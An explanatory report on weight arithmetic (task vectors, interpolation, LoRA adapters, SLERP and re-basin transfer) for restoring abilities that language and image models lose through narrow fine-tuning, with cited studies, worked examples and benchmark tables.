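# Restoring abilities to specialised AI models by adding, blending and swapping weights

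## Specialised models and the difference between two sets of weights

Weight arithmetic is a group of methods for changing what a trained AI model can do by adding, subtracting and averaging the numbers inside it, with little or no further training. A general model that is trained further for a single job, such as answering medical questions, often gets worse at other things it could do before. Weight arithmetic can restore many of those abilities.

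A language model is a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions that turns a piece of text into a prediction of what comes next. Its weights are the numbers in that chain that training sets. The "7B" model that the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released with *K2-Horizon* (2026) is a small model, and it has about 9 billion weights. The symbol θ (theta) stands for all of a model's weights together. Two models of the same design have the same number of weights in the same order, so anyone with both files can subtract one from the other, entry by entry, like two columns in a spreadsheet.

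### How a model becomes specialised

Models are trained in stages, and each later stage starts from the checkpoint (the saved weights) of the one before. The first stage, pretraining, takes most of the computing power. The model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge body of text. The largest *K2-Horizon* model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens. Most of a model's knowledge and general command of language come from this stage. The K2 Team then continued the same training on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text, a stage it calls mid-training.

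A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Instruction training teaches it to do both. According to *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), the model first learns to imitate example dialogues (supervised fine-tuning), then usually goes through further stages that optimise it for human or AI preferences, for instance by training it to prefer the better of two answers. "Fine-tuning" refers generally to any such continued training on a smaller, more selective set of examples.

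Specialisation is another round of training. A law firm or a hospital takes a finished model, often one that another organisation built, and trains it on legal or medical text. The starting model is the ancestor, θ0, and the result is the specialised model, θS. A model that somebody else trained from the same ancestor for another purpose, such as better conversation, is a sibling of the specialised model. These terms are relative, so an instruction-trained model is a descendant of its pretrained version and the ancestor of any model the hospital trains from it.

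### Why narrow training causes forgetting

In each of thousands of training steps, the procedure measures the model's error on a handful of examples, works out which small change to each weight would lower that error, and makes the change. If all the examples are medical, it measures only medical error. *Spectral Unforgetting* (Abro and Tahir, 2026) attributes forgetting to the goal of fine-tuning, which contains no term that protects unrelated abilities. The same weights serve many purposes, so a change that helps with diagnoses can spoil arithmetic, and nothing in the medical examples will correct the damage.

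When Abro and Tahir fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on medical questions, its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 93.0% to 1.1%. They made 14 specialised models in all, from two ancestors and seven tasks, and tested each on nine benchmarks outside its task. Thirteen of the 14 dropped by three points or more on at least one benchmark. Of the 126 combinations of model and benchmark, 30 got worse, 55 got better and the rest barely changed, so the average over all the benchmarks can be good even when one ability has collapsed.

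Specialisation can also weaken abilities other than school mathematics. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trained seven instruction-tuned models, the largest with 80 billion weights, on mixtures of general data with legal or medical data. After supervised fine-tuning on the legal mixture, the Llama models lost 4.3% of their original score on knowledge and skills, but 13.5% on following instructions, 16.6% on keeping track of a conversation over several turns, and up to 29.4% on working in other languages. The Qwen models lost only 2.1% on following instructions. The ancestor's model family seems to matter a good deal, and its size less than one might guess.

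*Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Mathematical Reasoning Finetuning through Mixed Training* (Reynolds, 2025) reports a small experiment which suggests that a model can learn a new skill without forgetting an old one. Reynolds first trained Flan-T5-Base, a model of only 250 million weights, on mathematics alone. Its mathematics score rose from 3.1% to 12.0%, but its accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 81.0% to 16.5% within the first 1,000 steps. When Reynolds instead trained the model on equal numbers of examples from both tasks, it reached the same 12.0% in mathematics and ended at 86.2% on the sentence task.

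Reynolds, however, knew which ability to protect and had the data for it. Thede and colleagues used mixtures that were already half general material, and forgetting still occurred; replacing the legal data with an entirely general set gave no consistent improvement. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) points out that developers usually keep some or all of an ancestor's original training text private, so most people cannot replay it. People often do have the ancestor's weights, which makes repairing the model afterwards appealing.

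"Forgetting" here means a fall in measured ability. If a model scores 1.1% on school mathematics, the score alone can't show whether the model has lost the mechanism for doing sums or still has it but no longer uses it when asked.

### Task vectors

Suppose someone saves the weights before a stretch of training and again after it. The difference is a task vector, written τ (tau):

τ = θ_after − θ_before

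It is a list as long as the model itself, and each entry records how far training moved one weight, and in which direction. There are three things to do with it. Adding it to a model applies the change, subtracting it applies the reverse, and multiplying it by a number first makes the change larger or smaller. That number is the coefficient, λ (lambda), so the general recipe is

θ_new = θ + λτ

If λ = 1 and θ is the weights before training, the sum is the trained model. The recipe becomes interesting when θ is the weights of another model. People name task vectors after the training they come from. A chat vector comes from training in conversation, a reasoning vector from training in step-by-step reasoning, and a safety vector from training in safe behaviour.

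Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) introduced the idea and the name in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. Much of their work used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, which they fine-tuned separately on eight tasks such as recognising cars or traffic signs. Subtracting a task's vector from the original model made it much worse at that task. In the largest version, average accuracy on the target tasks fell from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on ImageNet, a general image test, fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%. As a control, they subtracted random vectors whose length matched the task vector's in each layer. ImageNet accuracy again fell to 72.9%, but accuracy on the target tasks fell only to 60.9%, so the larger drop came from the task vector's direction rather than its length.

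They did the same with text. They trained the language model GPT-2 Large on toxic comments until 57% of what it wrote was toxic, then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. Toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and the model predicted encyclopedia text almost as well as before.

Restoration depends mostly on addition. A CLIP model with two task vectors added reached, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of two separate specialists. With all eight added, it reached 91.2%. Ilharco and colleagues chose λ by testing values on held-out examples. They stated that the models must share an architecture, and that in all their experiments the models had also started from the same pretrained weights. In their survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, Song and Zheng (2026) still rank that shared start as the most important condition for merging, the general term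 for making one model from the weights of two or more.

Plain task arithmetic has held up better than its refinements in at least one hard test. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) collected twelve publicly available descendants for each of four Llama and Qwen models and merged them in random groups with six methods. Only task arithmetic reliably gave improvements, though generally of less than 1% averaged over all tasks. The experiment tested whether merging miscellaneous models produces a better general one, which is harder than restoring one missing ability. Developers now routinely merge models that have distinct roles. The K2 Team trained five separate experts from one checkpoint of its largest model, for purposes such as search and tool use, and merged them in a few minutes with most of each expert's gains intact.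 For its smallest model, it combined two experts by task arithmetic.

### Interpolation

The simplest repair uses no sibling at all. It takes a weighted average of the specialised model and its ancestor, where α (alpha) is the specialised model's share:

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ0 + αθS

The formula gives the ancestor at α = 0, the specialised model at α = 1, and points on the straight line between them for values in between. If τS is the specialised model's task vector, θS − θ0, the formula rearranges to θ0 + ατS. So interpolation is the task-vector recipe with the ancestor as the starting model and α as the coefficient.

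### Adapters

A specialised model does not have to overwrite its ancestor. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced low-rank adaptation, which keeps the change in a separate file. Most of a language model's weights sit in large rectangular tables, or matrices. For a given matrix W0, Hu and colleagues freeze the original numbers and train only an addition to them:

W = W0 + s·BA

Here B is a tall, thin matrix and A is a short, wide one, and together they form the adapter. Their product BA has the same shape as W0. The scale s is a fixed number, which Hu and colleagues write as α/r; this report uses s to avoid confusion with the α of interpolation. B starts out as all zeros, so the model is identical to its ancestor when training begins.

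An adapter saves space because its two matrices, B and A, are thin. The attention layers of the 7B model in *K2-Horizon* have matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, or 16,777,216 weights each. For one such matrix, an adapter of rank 16 has a B of 4,096 by 16 and an A of 16 by 4,096. Each contains 65,536 numbers, so the adapter has 131,072 in total, 1/128 of the number in the full matrix. This limits what the adapter can express, because every row of the change BA has to be a mixture of the same 16 rows. Hu and colleagues hypothesised that adapting to a task needs only a simple change of this kind, and the hypothesis has held up fairly well. In the doctoral thesis *Model Merging*, Crisostomi (2026) finds a similar low-rank structure in the task vectors of ordinary fine-tuning, which does not impose it.

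Hu and colleagues used rank-4 adapters on two kinds of attention matrix in GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. This cut the storage for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. One ancestor with a hundred adapters therefore takes about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

### A model with four weights

An invented example shows how the three kinds of repair differ. The model has four weights, in a 2×2 matrix. Its specialisation is an adapter with s = 1, where B is the column (1, 2) and A is the row (1, −1), so BA has the rows (1, −1) and (2, −2). At this size an adapter saves nothing. A sibling of the model has had chat training instead.

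| | w1 | w2 | w3 | w4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor, θ0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Specialised model, θS | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Specialised task vector, τS | 1 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| Chat sibling | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Chat vector | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| (a) Interpolation, α = 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| (b) Specialised model plus chat vector, λ = 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (c) Specialised model, adapter removed | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

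Subtract the ancestor from row (a) and what remains is (0.5, −0.5, 1, −1), exactly half of τS. Interpolation has only shrunk the specialised task vector. Nothing has come in from anywhere else, and if an ability returns, it returns because less of the specialisation stands in its way. (Half the vector need not mean half the skill, or half the damage, since a real network's behaviour does not change in proportion to its weights.)

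Relative to the ancestor, row (b) is (1, 1, 2, −1), which is all of τS plus all of the chat vector. The chat vector adds a change that no choice of α could produce. The first weight requires α = 1, but the second weight would then be 0, and it is 2. The second weight also shows how the method can go wrong. Specialisation lowered it by 1 and chat training raised it by 2, so the sum raises it by 1 and reverses the specialist's change. A smaller λ reduces such conflicts but also brings in less of the chat training.

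Arithmetic with two task vectors can only produce models on a flat plane through the ancestor, and the best model may well lie off that plane. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Broader Look at Model Merging*, tested this by merging models for nine image tasks and then giving the result a little ordinary training. Accuracy rose by 9 to 20 points, depending on the merging method, and almost none of the gain came from movement within the space that the task vectors span. Ordinary training with just one example per class beat the best coefficients they could find.

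Row (c) matches the ancestor exactly. The specialised skill is gone, and everything the ancestor could do is back, because the ancestor's weights never changed. *ReasonCACHE* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning of a 7-billion-weight Llama model on mathematics substantially lowered its scores on three tests of general knowledge and common sense. Removing an adapter, by contrast, recovers the original model exactly.

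The three rows are not equally good evidence about the specialised model. Removing an adapter shows only that its owner kept the ancestor. A chat vector can supply an ability that the specialised model never had, so its success may reveal more about the sibling. Interpolation gives stronger evidence. Abro and Tahir's medical model, which fell to 1.1% on school mathematics, regained about 92% of the loss when they averaged its weights with its ancestor's. An ability can seem missing when it is still in the model but no longer reaches the output, and this is not unusual. Laubrock found that language models' internal activity can clearly separate human-written from AI-written texts while their answers fail to, and that instruction training made the answers worse on average.

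Such cases bear on proposals to build AI as a collection of bounded services instead of one general system. If a few minutes of averaging weights can give a service back the abilities of the model it was derived from, the service stays bounded only until someone does so. It is also unclear whether a specialised model was ever narrow if its lost abilities can be restored this easily.

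## Measuring what was lost and checking that the parts fit

A restoration begins with the same tests on three models: the ancestor, the specialised model and the candidate produced by combining weights. The tests cover the lost ability and the specialised skill, and a few control tasks cover abilities that nobody meant to change. Without the controls, an operation that restored instruction following but ruined arithmetic would look like a success.

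### Recovery and retention

Two ratios summarise the results. The recovery score is the share of the lost ability that came back, and the retention score is the share of the specialised skill that survived:

recovery = (restored − specialised) / (ancestor − specialised)

retention = restored skill / specialised skill

The scores in this example are invented:

| Percent correct | Ancestor | Specialised | Restored |
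|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (the lost ability) | 80 | 50 | 71 |
| Medical questions (the specialised skill) | 60 | 80 | 76 |
| School mathematics (a control) | 70 | 69 | 62 |

Recovery is (71 − 50) / (80 − 50) = 0.70, and retention is 76 / 80 = 0.95. Both look good, but the school mathematics score fell by seven points.

Retention is a lenient measure. The ancestor could already answer 60% of the medical questions, so a model that lost the whole specialisation would still have a retention of 60 / 80 = 0.75. A stricter measure is the share of the specialist's gain that the model keeps, which here is (76 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.80.

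Recovery is unreliable when the loss is small. On a test of 200 questions, chance alone typically moves a score near 70% by about three points. If the ancestor and the specialised model are only four points apart, recovery could take almost any value, so it makes sense to compute it only for clear losses. If the ancestor never had the ability, as with a pretrained model that can't hold a conversation, the sibling's score has to replace the ancestor's.

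### Losses that averages hide

Even on a single test, a model can forget a good deal without its score changing. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared models' answers to each question before and after almost 30 kinds of further training. They count a question as forgotten if the model answered it correctly before and incorrectly afterwards, and count the opposite change separately as a gain. They argue that knowing one US president does not make up for forgetting another.

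Guessing complicates the count. A model that guesses at random on yes/no questions, both before and after training, will seem to forget a quarter of them, because it is right half the time before and wrong half the time after. Harmon and colleagues therefore subtract the changes that luck would produce. They assume that a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among the k options. If its accuracy is a, lucky guesses then make up (1 − a)/(k − 1) of all questions, and the share of questions that it loses by chance is

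F_chance = (1 − a_before)/(k − 1) × (1 − a_after)

Suppose a model gets 70 out of 100 four-option questions right both before and after training, but 12 right answers have turned wrong and 12 wrong ones right (these numbers are invented too). Luck accounts for 0.3/3 × 0.3 = 0.03, or three questions in each direction. The other nine right answers that turned wrong are real losses, even though the average score did not change. The formula treats the two rounds of guessing as independent. A lightly edited model may well repeat its old guesses, in which case the correction subtracts too much.

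Recovery scores have the same problem. A score of 0.70 could mean that 70% of the lost correct answers came back, or that fewer came back and the model gained some new ones. Testing the candidate on only the questions the ancestor got right and the specialised model got wrong distinguishes the two cases.

Some apparent losses of knowledge are changes in how a model writes its answers. When Harmon and colleagues read individual outputs, they found coding models that put the answer inside Python code, or gave a number where the test asked for the letter of an option. The apparent loss depended heavily on how the scoring program extracted answers. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt helped, and this is worth trying before any arithmetic on the weights, because if the examples restore the score, the model had not lost the ability.

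### Four things that have to match

Models should match in architecture, ancestor, vocabulary and chat format before their weights are added, and it is best to check in that order. A mismatch in architecture usually stops the arithmetic with an error message, but with the other mismatches the arithmetic can finish and give a bad result without warning.

A model's file is a list of named tables of numbers, called tensors. To subtract one model from another, every tensor in one file must match a tensor in the other by name and shape. *Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) requires the models to have the same number of layers, the same number of attention heads and the same widths. If the shapes differ, the options are to look for a sibling model of the right size, translate the task vector with one of the methods described below, or train.

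Two models can have weights of the same shape without coming from the same pretrained model. The order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so swapping two of them, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change what the network computes. A single layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 equivalent orderings. Two models trained separately from scratch have their neurons in unrelated orders, so adding their weights position by position mixes neurons that do different jobs. Song and Zheng explain that models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model combine much better because fine-tuning keeps the order set in pretraining.

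A model's name is not a reliable guide to its ancestry. Cao and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model, descends from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, while the 70B model of the same name descends from the instruction-trained Llama 3.3. Subtracting a pretrained Llama from the 70B model therefore gives a reasoning vector that also contains all of Llama's instruction training. The size of the difference between two models' weights is a quick test of whether they are related. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so the difference between related models should be small compared with the weights themselves. If it is about as large as the weights, one of the files is probably the wrong one. If the models share no ancestor, their neurons need to be realigned before the weights are combined.

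The vocabulary matters because a model looks up each token by its number in a table with one row per token (the embedding layer). If a specialised model has gained tokens for a new language, its table has extra rows, which the check on shapes will reveal. Two vocabularies of the same size that number their tokens differently are more dangerous, because the sum then adds the row for one word to the row for another without raising an error. Comparing the tokenizer files shows whether the numbering matches. If it doesn't, one can leave the embedding layers out of the sum, as the work on chat vectors does.

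An instruction-trained model expects particular markers around each turn of a conversation. If they are wrong or missing, it can score badly even when nothing is wrong with its weights. Pretrained models can instead have trouble when given a chat format. When Harmon and colleagues gave coding models a chat format and no examples, the models might answer a question about US presidents and then continue writing code. After adding a sibling's chat vector, it makes sense to test the candidate in the sibling's format, since the vector comes from training in that format. A format mismatch is the easiest mismatch to fix, because it only requires changing the template and rerunning the tests.

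A dry run catches most remaining mistakes. Adding the specialised task vector to the ancestor must reproduce the specialised model's scores, as must adding a sibling's vector to the specialised model with λ = 0.

### Moving a task vector to another version of the base model

Developers often release a new version of a base model with the same shape as the old one, and people who fine-tuned the old version want to keep their work. Whether two such versions count as sharing an ancestor is a matter of degree. In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) subtracted the weights of the pretrained Llama 3.0 8B from those of its instruction-trained version and added the difference to the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, with no further training. The last column below gives the result of the recovery formula with Llama 3.1 Instruct in place of the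 ancestor.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | With the 3.0 difference | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 21.9 | 32.6 | 31.3 | 1.14 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 36.4 | 83.3 | 80.5 | 1.06 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 56.6 | 79.8 | 86.5 | 0.78 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 19.3 | 29.9 | 50.3 | 0.34 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 66.8 | 65.1 | 72.9 | −0.28 |

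The 10.7-point gain on GPQA was enough to pass the official Llama 3.1 Instruct. The two weak rows, MATH and MMLU, are more informative about how the method works. Llama 3.0 Instruct scores only 28.8% on MATH, so its task vector had little competition mathematics to transfer. When Lin and colleagues instead added the 3.1 difference to Llama 3.0, the MATH score rose to 44.7%. On MMLU, instruction training had lowered Llama 3.0's score by 1.8 points, and the transplanted difference lowered Llama 3.1's by 1.7. A task vector apparently transfers forgetting as well as skills, so a sibling needs testing on the control tasks too.

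Cao and colleagues found a simple rule that predicts the outcome fairly well. It takes the new base model's score and adds the change that the same training produced in the old one. For MATH in the table above, the rule gives 19.3 + (28.8 − 17.3) = 30.8, and the real score was 29.9. Across more than 500 results for each of two model sizes, the rule explained over 99% of the variation. Part of that fit is due to the wide range of scores across different tests. Individual predictions can still be off, as with IFEval, where the rule gives 78.5, nearly five points too low.

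In a transfer from Llama 3.0 to 3.1, the 70B model reached about 95% of the average performance of Llama 3.1 Instruct. Varying λ between 0.5 and 1.5 made little difference, and most tests peaked near 1. Some individual gains overstate the improvement in ability. The pretrained 70B model scored 1.3% on school mathematics, and 92.3% with the difference added. But the pretrained 8B model scored 50.0%, and a model almost nine times its size is very unlikely to be worse at mathematics. Much of the 91-point gain must therefore have come from answering in the expected form.

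Cao and colleagues also tried this on a model specialised for medicine, Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, which scored 52.3% on IFEval, compared with 66.2% for the general Llama 3 Instruct. They added its task vector to the pretrained Llama 3.1, and separately added half of that vector and half of Llama 3.1's chat vector. The medical figures are averages over six tests.

| | Following instructions | Medical tests | Retention | Share of medical advantage kept |
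|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 Instruct | 66.2 | 77.5 | | |
| Medical model | 52.3 | 93.0 | | |
| New base + full medical vector | 75.4 | 89.8 | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| New base + half medical, half chat | 82.3 | 84.1 | 0.90 | 0.43 |

The half-and-half model kept less than half of the medical model's advantage over a general one, even though its retention was 0.90. For most hospitals, adding the full medical vector to the newer base would be the better choice.

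The method also works when a model is specialised by further pretraining. Cao and colleagues continued Llama 3.1's pretraining on a document about a subject it did not know, then added the ordinary chat vector. The 8B model correctly answered 76.7% of 60 questions about the document, while Llama 3.1 Instruct answered none correctly. It also followed instructions slightly better than Instruct, but scored 9 points lower on writing code and 11 points lower on using tools.

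### When transfer between versions fails

To find where transfer breaks down, Lin and colleagues treated five checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, an open model, as separate versions. Three came from the main stage of pretraining and two from the mid-training that followed. They fine-tuned each on the same 220,000 mathematics examples and tested the resulting task vectors on the other checkpoints.

Transfer worked very well between the two mid-training checkpoints. The vector from the earlier checkpoint raised the later checkpoint's GSM8K score from 65.5% to 77.1%, higher than the 75.5% from fine-tuning the later checkpoint directly. But the vector from the earliest of the five checkpoints lowered the same score to 19.6%. All five come from a single training run, so a shared ancestor is not enough for transfer to work when a lot of training separates the two models.

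The target also has to be fairly capable. The three main-stage checkpoints gained something from one another's vectors, but even the best result for each was more than 20 points below direct fine-tuning. Distance between checkpoints can't alone explain these results, because the vector from the end of the main stage raised the first mid-training checkpoint's score by 4.1 points, while the reverse transfer, over the same distance, lowered the main-stage checkpoint's score by 1.8 points.

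Sometimes a specialised model has nothing worth transferring to a newer version. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.0 Instruct on Turkish and added the resulting weight changes to Llama 3.1 Instruct, whose score on a Turkish knowledge test rose from 27.7% to 43.2%. The same procedure for Sinhala lowered the score from 33.0% to 32.3%, because Llama 3.1 Instruct was already better at Sinhala than the fine-tuned Llama 3.0.

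A model that performs poorly after a transferred vector is added to its weights can still be a good starting point for training. Fine-tuning raised the OLMo model that had fallen to 19.6% to 78.6%, three points higher than the same checkpoint reached when fine-tuned without the vector.

### Realigning the neurons first

When two models have the same shape but no shared ancestor, one can try to put their neurons in matching order before adding anything. Methods that do this go by the name of re-basin, after the "basin" of low error in which a trained model sits. Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025), in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, developed a version called TransFusion for transformers, the design behind most current language models. It needs only the weights and works in four steps:

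1. Match the attention heads, which are units that work side by side within a layer. TransFusion compares their singular values, numbers that describe how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs and that stay the same however one shuffles its rows and columns.
2. Within each matched pair of heads, match the individual neurons whose weights are most alike.
3. Carry the new order through the connections that skip over a layer, so that the network still adds up the right neurons.
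4. Apply the reordering to the task vector, and add the result to the new base model.

The test used two CLIP image models with different pretraining. Adding the plain task vector for reading house numbers lowered accuracy on that task from 46.0% to 24.0%, while adding the realigned vector raised it to 49.6%. Accuracy on an unrelated set of images fell by 16.5 points with the plain vector and by 0.5 with the realigned one. Realignment therefore prevented a lot of damage but transferred little skill. The fine-tuned source model scored above 95% on house numbers, so the realigned vector achieved less than a tenth of the available gain.

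### Moving between models of different shapes

Reordering cannot help when one model is wider than the other. Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training*, match what the neurons do instead of where they sit. Their method, THESEUS, runs the same few batches of examples through both base models and records what goes into and comes out of each layer. It then finds the rotation that best turns model A's recorded numbers into model B's. If R_in is the rotation for a layer's inputs and R_out the one for its outputs, the translated task vector for that layer is

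τ_B = R_out τ_A R_inᵀ

From right to left, R_inᵀ converts model B's input into model A's coordinates, τ_A applies the change learned in model A, and R_out converts the result back. Rotations preserve length, so they cannot amplify directions that the examples barely cover.

In a transfer to a wider CLIP model, average accuracy on eight image tasks rose from 58.8% to 64.6% with a single batch of 32 images, and to 69.5% with 50 batches. Direct fine-tuning reached 90.4%, so the transfer with 50 batches achieved about a third of that gain. Padding the task vector with zeros to make it fit gave 58.5%, slightly below the starting accuracy. Between models of the same shape but different pretraining, THESEUS gained up to 15.2 points out of a possible 32.0, compared with 1.1 for TransFusion and 0.3 for plain addition. Plain addition lost 22 points in the house-number test, but it probably looks harmless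 here because the experimenters searched for the best λ, and a small λ limits the harm.

On text, THESEUS improved summarisation by moving a vector between two versions of T5, an older language model. This is still far from moving a chat vector from Llama to Qwen, which would also have to deal with a different vocabulary. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (2026) also uses rotations and a small set of examples, but adds a backward pass, the training step that traces errors back through the network.

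Adapters have the same difficulty, since an adapter only makes sense on top of the model it was trained with. Farhadzadeh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA-X*, deal with it in advance by restricting what the adapter can learn. One can break any weight matrix down into a set of directions and a strength for each. LoRA-X keeps the base model's directions fixed and trains only changes to the largest strengths. To move the adapter, it projects the change onto the directions of the new base model, and it skips layers where the two models' directions are too different. (For a square matrix of full rank this projection changes nothing, so there the method just copies the adapter and relies on the two models being alike.)

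Farhadzadeh and colleagues mostly tested image generators. They moved an adapter for a drawing style from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to a smaller model derived from it, and scored the pictures with an automatic estimate of human preference. The transferred LoRA-X adapter scored 0.307, slightly above the 0.296 of one trained directly on the smaller model. An ordinary rank-32 adapter scored 0.315 when trained on the smaller model and 0.247 when transferred to it. LoRA-X's restriction therefore lowers quality somewhat on the model an adapter is trained on, but makes the adapter transfer better. It doesn't help with adapters already trained the ordinary way. Their one language test moved an adapter between two checkpoints of TinyLlama, a small model, without loss. By their measure of similarity, transfer between different model families is much harder.

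### Choosing an operation

Which operation to try depends mostly on the files available. Most of these operations take minutes, so running two and comparing their results on recovery, retention and the control tasks is often quicker than predicting which will work.

| What one holds | Operation to try | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| The ancestor | Interpolate between it and the specialised model | Test several values of α, since the best one is hard to guess |
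| The ancestor and a sibling | Add the sibling's task vector to the specialised model | Gaps in the sibling's own abilities |
| A sibling and its base model, from a neighbouring version | Subtract within that version, then add the difference, starting at λ = 1 | A score below the specialised model's, which suggests that the versions are too far apart |
| A sibling of another shape, and some example inputs | Translate the task vector with THESEUS | Perhaps a third of the gain, on evidence mostly from image models |
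| The specialisation as a separate adapter | Remove it, or scale it down | The specialised skill goes too |
| A few examples of the lost ability | Put them in the prompt, then use them to choose α or λ | Keep other examples back for the final test |
| Enough examples to train on | Fine-tune briefly, starting from the best sum | New forgetting on the control tasks |

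## Blending a specialised model with its ancestor

Blending a specialised model with its ancestor needs only their two files and a choice of α, the specialised model's share:

θ(α) = θ0 + α(θS − θ0)

Abro and Tahir blended each of their 14 specialised models with its ancestor. Where fine-tuning had lowered a benchmark score, blending recovered 76% of the loss on average, and the models kept 97.5% of their scores on their own tasks. But fine-tuning had also improved many scores outside its task, and the blended models kept only 56% of those gains, because a single α shrinks helpful and harmful changes by the same proportion.

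Abro and Tahir's own method, DG-Hard, breaks the change in each weight matrix down into directions, each with a strength. For a square matrix, it resets directions weaker than about 2.86 times the median strength to the ancestor's values and keeps stronger ones in full. The idea is that the useful part of training makes a few strong changes, while the random noise of thousands of small steps spreads thinly over the rest. DG-Hard repaired 81% of the damage and kept 73% of the incidental gains, with almost the same scores on the models' own tasks. It also restored some safe behaviour. It was slightly worse than interpolation at preserving scores that fine-tuning had barely changed, with 85% of them staying less than three points below the ancestor's, compared with 90% for interpolation.

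### Straight lines and arcs

Many merging tools offer a second way to blend, spherical linear interpolation or SLERP. If each model's weights are an arrow with billions of coordinates, ordinary interpolation moves along the straight line between the two tips, and SLERP moves along an arc:

θ(α) = [sin((1 − α)Ω) / sin Ω] θ0 + [sin(αΩ) / sin Ω] θS

Ω = arccos(θ0 · θS / (‖θ0‖ ‖θS‖))

Here Ω is the angle between the arrows, and ‖θ‖ is the length of an arrow. The arc preserves length. If two arrows of length 1 are at right angles, the midpoint of the straight line between their tips has length 0.71, while the midpoint of the arc has length 1. *Collective Model Intelligence Requires Compatible Specialization* (2024) uses SLERP for this reason, since the average of two nearly opposite arrows would be close to zero. *Arcee's MergeKit* (2024), which describes a standard merging toolkit, takes SLERP's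 success as evidence that the curved path often passes through models with lower error.

SLERP and linear interpolation give almost the same result when a specialised model's weights are nearly parallel to its ancestor's, as they usually are. If specialisation moves the weights by 5% of their length, at right angles to the original weight vector, the angle Ω between the two models is about 3 degrees. At α = 0.5, SLERP then multiplies each model's weights by 0.5002 instead of 0.5. *Collective Model Intelligence Requires Compatible Specialization* switches to linear interpolation in such cases. *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Model Merging* (2026) leaves SLERP out of its main comparison, partly because with two models it searches the same one-dimensional range as linear interpolation.

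*Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Transfer via Model Merging* (2024) applies SLERP to task vectors, where it can make more of a difference because the task vectors of two siblings may point in quite different directions. This version can't blend a model with its ancestor, because the ancestor's task vector is zero and so has no direction.

### Choosing α

As α rises from 0 to 1, the specialised skill appears and the ability lost in specialisation fades. Either change can be sudden. If the skill appears before the ability fades, the values of α in between give a model with both. If it appears only after the ability has faded, no value of α gives both.

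A reasonable first guess for the blending weight is 0.5. *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested this value on an image model specialised in recognising 200 kinds of bird. On one of the study's measures, the score on a different set of birds rose from 71.6 to 82.3, and the score on the target birds went from 91.1 to 91.5. If 0.5 is not good enough, one can test a few values above and below it.

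It is also worth checking what α means. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025), the paper on a theorem-proving model, defines α as the base model's weight but soon afterwards describes a lower α as having more of the base model. Running the tests at α = 0 and α = 1 shows which model α refers to.

### Keeping a reasoning model reasoning

Reasoning models write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Many organisations have plenty of questions with good human answers, but no traces to go with them. Fine-tuning on such data shows the model thousands of examples in which the trace is empty, so it learns to skip the trace. Feng, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Instruction Tuning and Merging for Reasoning Model Adaptation*, fine-tuned reasoning models on such data anyway, then blended them with their ancestors. They chose the largest α at which the model still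 reasoned on every calibration example:

α* = max {α : ρ(α) = 1}

where ρ is the share of calibration examples on which the model writes a non-empty trace. The search goes as follows:

1. Set aside some examples of the new task. Feng and colleagues used 750 for programming in the language Rust and 400 for summarising text.
2. Blend at α = 0.5 and generate roughly the first 20 tokens of each response. This is enough, because a model that skips its trace closes it immediately.
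3. If the model starts a trace on every example, try a higher α, halfway to the lowest value that has failed (or to 1). If it doesn't, try a lower one, halfway to the highest value that has passed (or to 0).
4. Stop after at most eight rounds and keep the highest α that passed.

This is a binary search, which works because the reasoning rate only falls as α rises. It doesn't require grading answers or testing any other ability.

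The clearest case is OpenThinker 7B, a small open reasoning model that Feng and colleagues fine-tuned on 6,761 Rust programming problems. The unrelated tests in the table cover competition mathematics, instruction following and graduate-level science.

| OpenThinker 7B | Rust score | Average of three unrelated tests | Responses with reasoning | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56.9 | 45.4 | 100% | |
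| Fine-tuned | 57.3 | 32.9 | 0% | $2.55 |
| Fine-tuned, then blended | 60.7 | 46.0 | 98.6% | $2.84 |
| Reinforcement learning instead | 58.6 | 47.3 | 100% | $22.63 |

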